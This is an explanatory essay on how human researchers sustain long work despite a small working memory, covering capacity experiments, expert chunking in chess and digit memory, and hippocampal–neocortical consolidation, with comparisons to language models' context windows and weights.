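# How human researchers sustain multi-year lines of thought with a tiny working memory, and what AI instances lack

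## Working memory and the problem of multi-year thought

Working memory is psychologists' term for the few items a person can hold and manipulate at one moment, such as a phone number about to be dialed, the carried digit in a mental multiplication, or the subject of a sentence whose verb has not come yet. It empties quickly, yet a mathematician or biologist may spend ten years on one problem, accumulating more partial results, failed attempts, definitions and suspicions than anyone could hold in mind at once. How people sustain such long work with so small a working memory is a question for psychology and neuroscience, with some help from scientists' notebooks. It has lately become a practical question about AI too, because companies now run language models on long research tasks, and these systems' memory works quite differently.

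### Measuring working memory

The simplest test of working memory is the digit span. An experimenter reads out random digits at about one per second, and the listener repeats them in order. If the listener succeeds, the next list is one digit longer. The span is the longest list the listener can repeat reliably, which is about seven digits for most adults.

The Harvard psychologist George Miller made that number famous in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Seven kept turning up in experiments on how many digits people can repeat, how many objects they can take in at a glance, and how many categories they can tell apart when judging one stimulus at a time, such as the pitch of a single tone. Miller listed these results alongside the seven seas and the seven deadly sins, and suspected that the whole pattern was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". The paper does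 not claim that the mind has seven places, though readers often take it that way.

Miller emphasized that people stretch the limit by recoding what they hear into chunks, familiar patterns from long-term memory that each take up one place in working memory. This makes digit span a poor measure of how many places there are, because someone who hears 1, 9, 4, 5 may store one year instead of four digits.

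Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, treated the figure of seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and gathered many kinds of data supporting a smaller limit of three to five chunks. The smaller limit appears when the experimenter makes grouping and silent rehearsal difficult, for instance by having people repeat an irrelevant word aloud while they watch the list. Each item is then presumably its own chunk, and people recall about four. Cowan also distinguished the focus of attention, which is limited in how many chunks it can hold, from other stores that keep material without attention but only for a short time. Some memory researchers doubt that temporary storage needs its own theory, and suspect that the same rules of learning apply to short-term and long-term memory. The finding of about four chunks would still stand if they were right.

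With pictures there is a neater way to get a number. The experimenter flashes *N* coloured squares, waits about a second, then shows one of the squares again, sometimes in a new colour, and asks whether it has changed. Suppose a person holds *K* of the *N* squares. The tested square is then in memory with probability *K*/*N*, and the answer is right. Otherwise the person guesses "changed" with some probability *g*. So the rate of hits (real changes that the person reports) and the rate of false alarms (reports of a change where there was none) are

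*H* = *K*/*N* + (1 − *K*/*N*)*g*

*F* = (1 − *K*/*N*)*g*

and subtracting one from the other removes the guessing:

*K* = *N*(*H* − *F*)

A person who sees eight squares, catches 65% of the changes and gives false alarms on 15% of the trials without a change has a *K* of 8 × (0.65 − 0.15), which is 4.

Working memory capacity varies between people, though not by much. *High Working Memory Capacity at the Cost of Precision?* puts the range at about two items for some people and more than four for others, and notes that capacity correlates with reading comprehension, reasoning and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). But nobody holds forty items, so a working memory ten times larger than other people's cannot explain how someone stays with a problem for a decade.

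### Slots or a shared resource

The derivation of *K* assumes that a square is either in memory or not. Whether memory works like that is the main dispute in the field, and it has gone on for some twenty years.

*Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two theories of what limits working memory. In the "slots" theory, a person stores each item in its own slot and recalls it precisely. Once the slots are full, at roughly four items, the person can't store any more and has to guess the rest. In the "resource" theory, there is no limit on the number of items, but they all share one supply, so each added item makes the others less precise. With many items, every memory is so imprecise that its errors look like guesses. If the resource theory is right, the formula above will still give a number, perhaps even one near four, but that number will partly reflect how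 precise a memory the test requires.

Schneegans and Bays (2016), in *No fixed item limit in visuospatial working memory*, tested the two theories with a pointing task. People saw up to eight objects and then pointed to where one of them had been. If memory has two or three slots, errors should grow until the slots are full and then level off, because any further objects would not be stored and so could not make memory of the others less precise. Instead, the scatter of responses rose steadily from one object to eight, and so did response times, even on trials where people had clearly picked out the right object.

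Some evidence counts against the most flexible version of the resource theory. If the resource were that flexible, people should be able to choose between remembering a few items in fine detail and remembering many items coarsely. A fixed set of slots would not allow that choice. *Visual Working Memory Cannot Trade Quantity for Quality* reports that people cannot make this trade.

Few people can now defend the simplest slot model, in which working memory holds each item equally well until the slots are full. *Failure of self-consistency in the discrete resource model of visual working memory*, which itself favours the resource side, describes the fall in precision with each added item as well established. The surviving slot models are mostly hybrids, with a maximum number of items and a shared resource below that maximum. The experiments test memory for coloured patches and positions on a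 screen, which are very different from the contents of a proof. For the problem of long research, however, both models lead to the same conclusion, because four sharp items or eight vague ones are still a tiny part of what a researcher knows about a problem.

### What has to last

A mathematician in the third year of work on a conjecture sits down on a Tuesday morning with nothing from Monday still in working memory. Dinner, the news and the commute have pushed it all out several times over. The mathematician still picks up roughly where Monday's work stopped, knowing that one lemma is missing, that the obvious way to prove it fails, more or less why it fails, and which of the remaining ideas to spend the morning on.

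An episode is one uninterrupted stretch of work like this, and a handoff is the transfer of the problem's state from one episode to the next. Ten years of working days contain more than two thousand episodes, with a handoff between each. Smaller handoffs also happen within a morning, whenever the phone rings or one part of an argument has to wait for another. Working memory loses all or nearly all of its contents at each handoff, so something else must carry the state of the problem across minutes, nights and years. In practice, this is some mixture of long-term memory, paper and other people.

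Whatever the mixture, it has four jobs to do:

- storing results, including the failures and the reasons for them;
- finding them again at the moment they bear on something, which is often not a moment anyone foresaw;
- reorganising them, so that forty scattered observations become one idea, or a wrong way of putting the question gives way to a better one;
- choosing what to do next, and that includes deciding when to give up on an approach.

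A person can do one of these four jobs well and still fail at another. A researcher with a complete laboratory diary can forget that a particular entry exists. Someone with superb recall can stay stuck for years inside the terms in which they first met the problem. And a person may have all the results in good order and spend the next eighteen months on the wrong one. Working memory has a part in all four jobs, since people have to bring material back into it to think about it, but it can't do any of them alone for longer than a minute or so.

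### Weights, tokens and context

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes what is likely to come next, one token at a time. A token can be a whole word, a fragment of a word, or a single character. By the rule of thumb in Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words.

The model draws on two sources when it produces an answer. One is its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its computation. They are learned from a very large body of text, and Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls the knowledge in them parametric memory. The other source is the text in front of the model, which includes the instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents and search results. The context window is the maximum amount of this text that the model can take into account at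 once, and Anthropic's *Context windows* notes that it must also hold the model's response.

An AI instance is one running copy of a model with its own context, together with any continuation of that copy through summaries or notes. A company can run thousands of instances of a model at once. They have the same weights, but nothing that happens in one context reaches another unless somebody passes text between them.

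The model keeps nothing between requests. *Context Windows Aren't Memory*, a newsletter for people who build software on these models, calls them "stateless", meaning that each call to the model is independent of the others. A chat seems continuous because the application resends the whole conversation at every turn. A new session starts with an empty context, apart from whatever the software puts there. The old transcript usually still exists on a server, but it has no effect on the model until a person or a program puts it back into a context. The session doesn't change the weights either, so an instance that has worked on a proof for a week has the same weights as on the first day.

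Developers commonly get around this in two ways. In compaction, when the window is nearly full, the application has the model summarize everything so far and replaces the original text with the summary, which can lose details. In written memory, the instance saves notes to a file, and the software inserts them at the start of a later session.

Weights are only normally fixed, because a developer can always train a model further, usually by fine-tuning, which Anthropic's *Glossary* describes. But further training is a separate operation, and customers cannot always get it. OpenAI does not offer it for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. The same listing dates the model's release to 17 November 2026 and the end of its knowledge to 18 May, so information about the six months between has to come from the context.

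### A million tokens

In late 2026, the leading models have context windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output, and TrustList lists the same figures for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a million tokens for Anthropic's strongest public model. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a window of 1,048,576 tokens, and Yang (2026), in a report for the Chinese site DoNews, says that input, reasoning and output share that window.

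A million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 words by Google's rule of thumb, or three copies of *Moby-Dick* by Anthropic's comparison. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Fable 5.2 at 103 tokens per second. At that speed, an instance writing without a break would fill a million-token window in about two hours and forty minutes if all of its output stayed in the context, and sooner if it also read anything. A large window therefore postpones the problem of the handoff but does not remove it.

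A person can hold only about four items in working memory, but the brain changes with use, so Monday's work alters, at least slightly, what that person brings to it on Tuesday. A model can have the full text of several books in its context, yet nothing it learns during a session stays in its weights.

Anthropic describes the context window as a "working memory", and the quotation marks are warranted, partly because the window and human working memory are measured in different units. A chunk can be an entire theorem for someone who knows the theorem well, while a token is about four characters, so dividing a million tokens by four chunks gives a meaningless number.

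The limits also differ in kind. Psychologists infer human capacity from errors, and they still disagree about whether it has a sharp cutoff. A company chooses and publishes the size of a context window. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists Claude Opus 4.6 with 200,000 tokens in one product, 500,000 in another and a million in a third. Newer Claude models return an error if the text exceeds the window. Text within the window stays exactly as it was instead of fading within seconds, although Anthropic warns that more context is not automatically better, because models use long contexts unevenly.

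For research, the most important difference is that working memory holds what a person is thinking with right now, while a context window holds everything the model has available, much of which may have no bearing on the next step. At Anthropic's rate of about 500 pages to 200,000 tokens, a full one-million-token window holds about 2,500 pages. That makes it closer to a notebook than to the four things a person can hold in mind, except that it is cleared when the session ends.

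## Chunking and long-term working memory in experts

In 1946 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published a study of how chess players of different strengths choose a move. He found that masters considered better moves than weaker players but, surprisingly, didn't consider more of them or look further ahead. De Groot then showed players a position for a few seconds, took it away, and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters put back nearly every piece, and weaker players put back far fewer.

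### Chess positions

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated de Groot's memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each saw middle-game positions of about 25 pieces for five seconds at a time. On average the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. De Groot's masters had placed 23 or 24 correctly, but some of the new positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and the master complained of trouble making sense of those. On calmer positions the master's score rose from 62% to 81%.

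Chase and Simon also scattered the pieces at random over the board. Playing strength then made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. Masters' better memory is therefore limited to positions that make sense.

Chase and Simon explained chess experts' recall in terms of chunks, which are familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns. A player who recognises a chunk puts only a label for it into working memory and uses that label to retrieve the pattern from long-term memory. Chase and Simon estimated that recognising a chunk and storing its label takes about two seconds. After that, the player can recover the pieces in it at a few tenths of a second each.

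If that is right, the pauses should fall between chunks, and the results fit this prediction. Pieces that a player put down in quick succession tended to defend each other, stand next to each other or share a colour. When a player paused for more than two seconds, the pieces before and after the pause were related in these ways about as often as expected by chance. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour, which are among the most common patterns in chess.

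The master recalled more chunks than the beginner, nearly eight per middle-game position against about five. This did not fit the idea that everyone has the same few places in working memory, which implies that the master should have had larger chunks but no more of them. The master's first chunks were larger, at 3.8 pieces against the beginner's 2.4. The study had only three participants. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon later found in *Expert Chess Memory* that masters use substantially larger chunks than the 1973 master did. In *Chunks in expert memory*, players mostly put back no more than three chunks, which is close to the limit of about four that other experiments suggest.

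Later studies also found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards. *Five Seconds or Sixty* attributes this to the large number of patterns that masters know, since a few small ones will appear on a random board by chance. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin had used a computer model to estimate that number at between 10,000 and 100,000. Even the low end of that range is thousands of times the capacity of working memory.

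Chunks save space, but recognising one also brings to mind plausible moves, possible plans and a judgement of that part of the board, according to the theory as Gobet (2000) explains it in *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory*. This would explain de Groot's first finding, that masters find better moves than other players without searching more.

### Eighty digits

Chess masters have already acquired their skill when they are tested, so the experimenter can't tell how much of it was talent. Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, avoided this problem by watching an ordinary student practise for two years. The student was Steve Faloon, called SF in the papers. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Anders Ericsson remembers him as about as typical an undergraduate as they could have hoped to find. SF practised the usual digit-span test, except that after a failure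 the next list was one digit shorter.

On the fourth day SF said he had reached his limit, but on the fifth his span jumped. He was a good long-distance runner, and he had started to hear some of the digits as running times. Later he used ages and dates for groups of digits that could not be times. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon reported in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) that his span rose from 7 digits to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice.

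Suppose SF hears the fifteen digits 3 4 9 2 1 9 4 6 8 9 3 7 0 5 2. He knows how long the list will be and has decided in advance to divide it into two groups of four and one group of three, and to hold the rest by silent repetition. *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) reports that he really used the first three codes below.

| Digits | What SF makes of them | Place in the list |
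|---|---|---|
| 3492 | 3:49.2, near the world record for the mile | first group of four |
| 1946 | one year after the Second World War | second group of four |
| 893 | 89.3 years old, a very old man | group of three |
| 7052 | nothing; he repeats the sounds | end |

After hearing 3 and 4, he could tell the group would be a running time. The 9 narrowed it to a near-record mile, and the 2 gave the tenths of a second. While he worked this out, the next group's digits were already arriving, and he had to hold them as sounds. When Chase and Ericsson interrupted him at random moments, they found that his coding lagged four to seven seconds behind the voice reading the digits, and that he had only the latest group or two in working memory. Earlier groups, such as the near-record mile, were already in long-term memory. If he then heard a second near-record mile, such as 3493, he stored it as a tenth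 of a second slower than the first.

No one can remember 79 digits with chunks alone. Seven groups of four would make only 28, and a person can reliably keep only three or four groups in order, which makes about 16. SF's span stopped rising at 18 digits. It began to rise again when he combined the groups into larger groups, and when he reached the limit of that arrangement, he added another level. At 80 digits he was using a hierarchy of 22 groups. He never combined more than four groups into a larger one, because with five he lost track of their order.

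This hierarchy is a retrieval structure, a learned set of cues that lets an expert store and recover material in long-term memory quickly. The traditional example is the method of loci, in which an orator imagines one item of a speech in each room of a familiar house and later recalls the items by imagining a walk through the rooms. Instead of rooms, SF used positions in the hierarchy, such as "second group of four". When he thought of that position, he remembered "one year after the war", and from that he recalled 1946.

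Two other students show what the structure adds. One invented an elaborate system of dates and times, so that 9365342 became 3:42 in the afternoon on 3 September 1965. But she formed her groups as they occurred to her and had no places prepared for them. She got stuck at about 18 digits and eventually gave up. Chase and Ericsson taught SF's whole system to the other student, who was also a runner. After about 75 hours of practice, he was slightly ahead of where SF had been at that stage.

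SF's timings also fit. He took 4.4 seconds to name the group before or after a given one when both were under the same heading, and 10.1 seconds when they were not.

Practice improved SF's use of long-term memory for digits but did not enlarge his working memory. When Chase and Ericsson had him recite the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds between hearing a list and recalling it, he lost little except the last group of digits, which he had been repeating to himself. At the end of an hour's session, he could recall more than 90% of the digits he had heard that day, while a beginner recalls almost none. When the experimenters switched from digits to consonants after three months of practice, his span was about six.

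*Simulation of Expert Memory Using EPAM IV* (Richman, Staszewski and Simon, 1995) describes another student, DD, who used similar methods and reached 104 digits after about 865 sessions. A person can apply such a skill to new material by learning to translate it into the old kind. *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory in Contemporary Expertise Research* (Delaney, 2018) describes how Rajan, a memorist with a trained memory for digits, reached a span of 26 for a set of ten arbitrary symbols after eight sessions, once he could turn each symbol into a digit fast enough. It also describes a woman who had never played chess, whom Ericsson and a colleague taught to memorise chess positions over 50 hours. She could put the pieces back, but what she had stored was no use for playing.

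### Long-term working memory

A researcher has to think with stored material as well as recite it. In 1995 Ericsson and Walter Kintsch, a psychologist of reading, extended the account of SF into a general theory of how experts do this. Until then most psychologists had thought long-term memory too slow and unreliable for the purpose. In one textbook experiment that Delaney cites, people forgot half of a list of paired items within 48 seconds, but the items were unrelated. Ericsson and Kintsch argued that experts can quickly store and reliably retrieve meaningful material from their own field. They called this ability long-term working memory. It is an acquired skill in using long-term memory rather than an additional store.

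In the theory, an expert who completes a step of thinking stores the result in long-term memory and keeps only a cue to it in working memory. When the expert needs the result for a later step, the cue brings it back. The expert can attach the result to a retrieval structure, as SF did, link it to other results and to patterns already in memory, or do both. These skills are specific to a field. They depend on knowing what will matter later, because the expert has to choose the cue before needing the result.

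The theory predicts that interruption by an unrelated task will wipe out material held in working memory but spare most of what is in long-term memory. Neil Charness had already found in 1976 that an extra task between seeing a chess position and rebuilding it reduced players' recall very little.

Reading is a better test for most people. *The Role of Long-term Working Memory in Text Comprehension*, by Kintsch, Patel and Ericsson, treats ordinary comprehension as a kind of expert performance. Murray Glanzer and colleagues interrupted readers with an unrelated sentence after every sentence of a familiar text, and the readers took only about 0.4 seconds longer per sentence. With difficult, unfamiliar texts, interruptions in mid-sentence added 1.3 to 1.8 seconds. So readers had stored what they had read, and they stored it better when they knew the subject.

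Most of the early experiments tested whether readers could recognise or recall what the text had said. Foroughi, Werner and colleagues (2015), in *Interruptions Disrupt Reading Comprehension*, objected that understanding a text often means connecting points from different parts of it, and they found that interruptions do impair this. Delaney and Ericsson (2016) replied that the material is still stored but is harder to reach, and that readers have to restore their access to it when they resume. This is plausible, but it concedes something, since the original theory held that interruptions would not impair later comprehension. Delaney adds that long, demanding interruptions do most of the harm, at least for readers with small working memories, and that it is surprising how much survives.

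The comprehension result matters more than the recall result for a research handoff, because someone who returns to a proof after a phone call needs to see how its parts fit together, not just remember each part separately.

### Gobet's objections and templates

Gobet first complains that the theory is too vague to test. Ericsson and Kintsch don't define the patterns in long-term memory that the theory depends on, and they don't say how long a cue takes to store or how quickly it fades. They also use "retrieval structure" for different things. SF's hierarchy took months to build and worked for any list of digits, while the structure a reader builds for a text takes seconds and fits only that text.

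His second complaint is about chess, which Ericsson and Kintsch had offered as some of their best evidence. They proposed that masters have a retrieval structure corresponding to the 64 squares of the board, which lets them store pieces one at a time. If so, masters should recall random positions well when they have enough time, but they don't. Pertti Saariluoma dictated positions at two seconds per piece, or about 50 seconds for a full board. Masters recalled most of the real positions but no more than about 60% of the random ones. In another experiment he dictated whole games to players who could not see a board. Masters could then place more than 90% of the pieces, even when the moves were random but legal. When the moves could be illegal, the figure fell to about 20%.

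Gobet (2000) combines the two complaints in *Long-Term Working Memory*. He wrote the theory as a computer program, filling in the missing details himself. The program had two adjustable probabilities, one of storing a piece or pattern in the retrieval structure and one of combining patterns into a new one. By changing these, he could make the program's recall of random positions cover about half of all the results possible in principle, so the theory did not predict very much. The program matched real players only when it often failed to store things. But Ericsson and Kintsch could fairly disown the details that Gobet had guessed.

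Gobet and Simon's alternative is template theory. A template is a large chunk with slots for the details that vary. For a familiar type of position, it might fix the places of about a dozen pieces and leave a slot for a bishop whose square varies. A master who recognises the position has most of it at once and needs only a fraction of a second to fill each slot, whereas learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds. A random board matches no template, so the master has no slots to fill.

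The theory also accounts for how well players recall several boards seen in quick succession. A master can use one template per board, but working memory has room for only about four templates, and recall does drop at four or five boards. One master practised for 150 sessions with a special mnemonic and levelled off at around eight boards.

Ericsson and Kintsch answered their critics in 2000, and Delaney, who has worked with Ericsson, restates their side of the dispute. In their view, SF's retrieval structure is a set of cues rather than slots, and a cue picks out the right digits only in combination with others, such as how recently he heard them. The theory therefore doesn't predict perfect recall, and failures on random boards are less damaging to it than Gobet suggests. Delaney also concedes most of Gobet's first complaint by granting that the theory is a verbal framework whose predictions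 are sometimes underspecified, and wants someone to turn it into a working model.

On the evidence so far, Gobet is right about chess, and Ericsson and Kintsch are right about people who deliberately train their memories. Gobet himself accepts that people trained on digit spans and waiters who memorise orders use retrieval structures. Most importantly for research, both sides agree that experts can store new material from their own field in long-term memory within seconds, and that this depends on patterns they learned over years.

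### How expert knowledge changes shape

The kinds of patterns experts use also change as they learn. Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser (1981) asked physics novices and experts to sort problems into groups. Novices grouped problems by the objects pictured, such as pulleys, while experts grouped them by the physics needed for the solution. An expert might therefore put a pulley problem with one that had no pulley if both were about forces. Delaney cites this as an example of how experts recode what they see into categories that are useful for the task. A physicist who has stored a hundred problems this way can look at a new pulley problem and recall those with the same solution, whereas a novice will recall other problems with pulleys.

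In medicine, recall does not always improve with expertise. Gobet notes several studies in which people at different stages of training read a patient's case and then recalled it, and those at an intermediate level remembered the most. One explanation is that detailed knowledge merges into higher concepts with experience. A student who reads about fever, shaking chills and falling blood pressure connects them by working through what bacteria do in the bloodstream, whereas an experienced doctor thinks "sepsis" and may not store the rest. Ericsson and Kintsch favoured an explanation of this sort, in which experts select abstract information.

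But the recall scores are only weak evidence for merging, though they are consistent with it. Doctors may also recall less because they reach the diagnosis sooner and stop reading, or because they are used to having the patient's chart in front of them. They are also older than students, and recall declines with age. Gobet adds that a doctor weighing one diagnosis against another needs the details, so discarding them would be an odd use of long-term working memory.

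If knowledge does merge in this way, experts can think about more at once. With four places in working memory, a novice can hold four symptoms, while an experienced doctor can hold four diseases. This change takes years, and the next section covers what the brain may be doing in that time.

Pattern recognition can also do harm. Delaney describes work by Merim Bilalić and colleagues in which the patterns that chess masters recognised when they first saw a position constrained their later thinking about it. A researcher who has learned to see a problem very efficiently in one way may have the same trouble.

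### From minutes to years

Most of these experiments are short. The chess players looked at the board for five seconds and rebuilt it in about a minute. SF's sessions lasted an hour. The longest delay Chase and Ericsson report before testing him on particular digits was a few days, and he still recognised many of the groups. No participant in these studies set aside unfinished reasoning for six months and then tried to continue it.

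The studies show how a mathematician can start work on a Tuesday morning with an empty working memory. A finding such as "the obvious proof fails because the error terms don't shrink" may have taken three weeks to reach, but it now takes up only one place in working memory. The field's standard theorems and techniques are also chunks, and they last for decades, much as a chess master's pawn chains do. The experiments leave open how well people remember the particulars of one problem, though SF's results give a hint. An hour after a list, he still knew his code for a given group, and often roughly where it had been in the hierarchy, but he almost never knew which group had come next. When he recalled a whole session, he went through it by type of race, from the shortest to the longest. He remembered the meanings better than the order, and a mathematician needs to remember both when working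 on a proof.

Research also differs from these tasks in that the necessary chunks may not exist yet. SF had been a runner for years before the digit experiments, and the chess master could already recognize a castled king. A mathematician working on a new problem may have to invent the concept that would combine forty observations into one chunk, which none of these experiments required.

Finally, the participants knew what they would have to recall. SF prepared his places before the first digit because he knew he would have to recall every digit in order. A researcher often can't tell which of this month's failures will matter in four years, or what they will matter to, and so can't choose good cues for them now. Michael Faraday numbered and indexed his laboratory notes, so he could look for an old result under a heading he had not been thinking of when he recorded it.

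## Complementary learning systems in the brain

Experts store new material from their field in seconds, but they take years to learn the patterns that let them do so. One influential explanation of these two speeds is that the brain has two learning systems.

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995) that the hippocampus, a small curved structure deep in each temporal lobe, quickly records individual experiences, while the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, slowly learns what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus would in effect train the neocortex during consolidation, the process by which a new memory becomes stable and joins existing knowledge. Others had suggested similar divisions of labour, beginning with David Marr in 1971. The 1995 paper added an explanation, based on experiments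 with artificial neural networks, of why a brain should need both systems.

### Why one network is not enough

Suppose a small network has to learn which birds fly. It has three inputs, "robin", "bird" and "penguin", each with its own weight. A robin turns on "robin" and "bird", and a penguin turns on "penguin" and "bird". The network's output is the sum of the weights of the active inputs, where 1 means the animal flies and −1 means it doesn't. All the weights start at zero. After each example, the learning rule changes the weights of the active inputs by equal amounts to reduce the error.

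| Training | "robin" weight | "bird" weight | "penguin" weight | Answer for a robin | Answer for a penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robins only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Then penguins only | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Or then penguins mixed with robins | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Training on penguins alone undoes most of what the network had learned about robins, because the two birds share a weight. If they shared three inputs instead of one, the output for a robin would fall to about −0.31, which would mean that robins can't fly. When training alternates between the two birds, each pulls the shared weight back after the other has moved it, and the network comes to distinguish them by the weights they don't share.

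Researchers call this loss catastrophic interference. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 by giving a neural network a standard memory test, in which the learner studies a list of word pairs such as locomotive–dishtowel and then a second list with new partners, such as locomotive–banana. People who have mastered the second list can still recall more than half of the first. The network lost virtually all of the first list before it got anything right on the second. *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks* reports the same problem in a network with more brain-like units. After training on a second task, its accuracy on the first was 0.52, no better than chance, while its accuracy on the second had risen to 0.69. Mixing the two tasks during training preserved performance on both.

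Giving every item its own weights would stop new facts about penguins from interfering with old ones about robins. In the small network, that would mean removing "bird". But then nothing the network had learned about robins would help it with a sparrow. McClelland and colleagues trained a larger network, designed by David Rumelhart, on facts about eight plants and animals. They then added one fact about a sparrow, that it is a bird, and trained the network on it along with the old facts. The network also gave correct answers about what a sparrow has and can do, wherever the birds it had already learned about had those traits in common. It could do this because similar things used overlapping weights, but that overlap also causes interference. When they trained the same network on penguins alone, its answers about the other animals, and to a lesser extent even the plants, shifted toward swimming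 and not flying.

Slow learning is necessary for another reason, which is that single experiences are unreliable. Suppose a weight *w* should reflect how strongly two units *i* and *j* tend to be active together. A simple learning rule is

Δ*w* = *ε*(*a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ − *w*)

where *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ are the activities of the two units in the latest experience and *ε* is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. If *ε* is 1, the weight reflects the latest experience and nothing else. If *ε* is 0.01, it is a running average over roughly the last hundred. In one model of vision that McClelland and colleagues cite, the regularities were so faint that the network needed about 8,000 images to find out which way to change its weights. And in a network with several layers, the right change to one weight depends on all the others, so large changes made at once tend to undo each other.

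A fast learner of this kind can therefore remember yesterday but can't estimate what usually happens, and a slow one has the opposite problem.

### From the hippocampus to the neocortex

In the theory, an experience first produces a pattern of activity across the neocortex, and nerve pathways carry a compressed version of it to the hippocampus. There it activates a small set of neurons, each responding to a particular combination of features. In the dentate gyrus, one of the first regions it reaches, perhaps one neuron in a hundred is active at a time. Two similar experiences therefore activate mostly different neurons, an effect neuroscientists call pattern separation, so storing the second does little damage to the memory of the first.

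The connections among the active neurons strengthen quickly, so part of the pattern can later bring back the rest. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) gives the example of someone who once met a lion at a watering hole. Seeing the watering hole again reactivates part of the stored pattern, and the hippocampus completes it. Return pathways then recreate something like the original activity in the neocortex, so the person remembers the lion and stays away.

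The same thing happens during rest and sleep without any prompt from the surroundings, and this is called replay. Each replay changes the neocortical weights a little. Other replays and new experiences come in between, so the neocortex gets the mixed training that preserved both birds in the small network. Recordings from rats support the idea. Some hippocampal cells fire when the rat is at a particular place, and they fire again in sequence while it rests, about twenty times faster, so one night has room for many repetitions. Rats consolidate memories less well when experimenters disrupt the bursts of activity in which replay happens.

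On this account, the brain has to protect old knowledge by mixing it in with the new, but nobody knows how it selects what to mix in. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus may replay other recent experiences, or that the neocortex may generate suitable activity from what it already knows. Something like the second seems necessary for knowledge that left the hippocampus long ago.

Hippocampal traces also fade, so the neocortex has limited time to learn from them. It easily learns what many experiences share, but details unique to one experience may fade before it learns them. That would explain why old memories tend to be schematic. A mathematician might remember for decades that a method fails on a certain kind of problem but forget within weeks the calculation that showed it.

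### Amnesia

In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner described H.M., a man who had lost large parts of both hippocampi and some nearby tissue in an operation. His intelligence was normal, and his memory of the more distant past seemed normal too. But he could hardly form any new memories of events, and he had also lost much of his memory of the weeks and months before the operation. Patients with such damage still learn some things gradually. They get better over several sessions at tracing a figure seen in a mirror, and after studying examples of a category they can judge whether a new item belongs to it as well as people without the damage. One would expect this if the neocortex were still learning slowly on its own.

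In severe cases, the loss reaches back 15 years or more and spares only older memories. But patients vary in how much tissue they have lost, and researchers didn't control what they learned or when. Animal experiments can control these factors. Jeansok Kim and Michael Fanselow gave rats 15 pairings of a tone with a shock in an unfamiliar chamber, then removed the hippocampus 1, 7, 14 or 28 days later. Back in the chamber, rats that had surgery after one day showed hardly any fear. The longer the delay before surgery, the more fear the rats showed. Stuart Zola-Morgan and Larry Squire found something similar in monkeys, which forgot objects they had learned two or four weeks before surgery but not those they had learned earlier.

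Rats without a hippocampus remembered last month's shock better than yesterday's, so something must have strengthened the older memory outside the hippocampus in the meantime. This also rules out the simpler explanation that the brain makes two copies of every memory at the start, one in the hippocampus that fades fast and a durable one elsewhere. If it did, the rats should have remembered yesterday's shock at least as well as last month's, since the durable copy of yesterday's had had less time to fade.

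McClelland and colleagues reproduced Kim and Fanselow's results with a simulated neocortex. This is weaker support than it sounds, because they adjusted the learning rate to fit the data and, instead of simulating the hippocampus, assumed it would replay the memory once a day.

### Rats with a schema

The biggest challenge to the theory came from an experiment in Edinburgh. Tse and colleagues (2007), in *Schemas and memory consolidation*, trained rats in an arena with six places where food could be buried, each with its own flavour. A rat that tasted banana in the start box, for example, had to dig in the banana place to get more. The rats took several weeks to learn all six pairs of flavour and place. The experimenters then replaced two of the pairs with new flavours in new places nearby, and gave the rats one trial with each.

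The rats remembered both new pairs the next day. A day later, the experimenters removed the hippocampus from some of them, and after recovery these rats still remembered the pairs but could not learn any more. Other rats lost the hippocampus only three hours after the single trial, and they forgot the new pairs. The hippocampus had therefore been necessary for the learning, but within 48 hours the memory no longer depended on it. In Kim and Fanselow's rats, that change had taken weeks.

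Tse and colleagues attributed the speed to a schema, an organised body of knowledge into which new items fit. To test whether the rats had merely got used to the arena, they trained another group in two rooms. The pairing of flavours and places stayed the same in one room and changed every two sessions in the other. The rats became familiar with both rooms, but they remembered new pairs a day after a single trial only in the consistent one.

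Critics proposed that the neocortex might have stored the pairs itself and needed only a few hours for its synapses to stabilise, in which case no memory had moved there from the hippocampus. *Does assimilation into schemas involve systems or cellular consolidation?* (2008) rejects this reading and outlines experiments that could decide between the two explanations. A follow-up, *Schema dependent gene activation and memory encoding in neocortex* (2011), found that learning new pairs strongly activated certain genes in the rats' prefrontal cortex, and that drugs acting there could prevent the learning. The neocortex evidently takes part very early, which counts against the idea that it learns slowly but does not show whether the hippocampus passes the memory to it afterwards.

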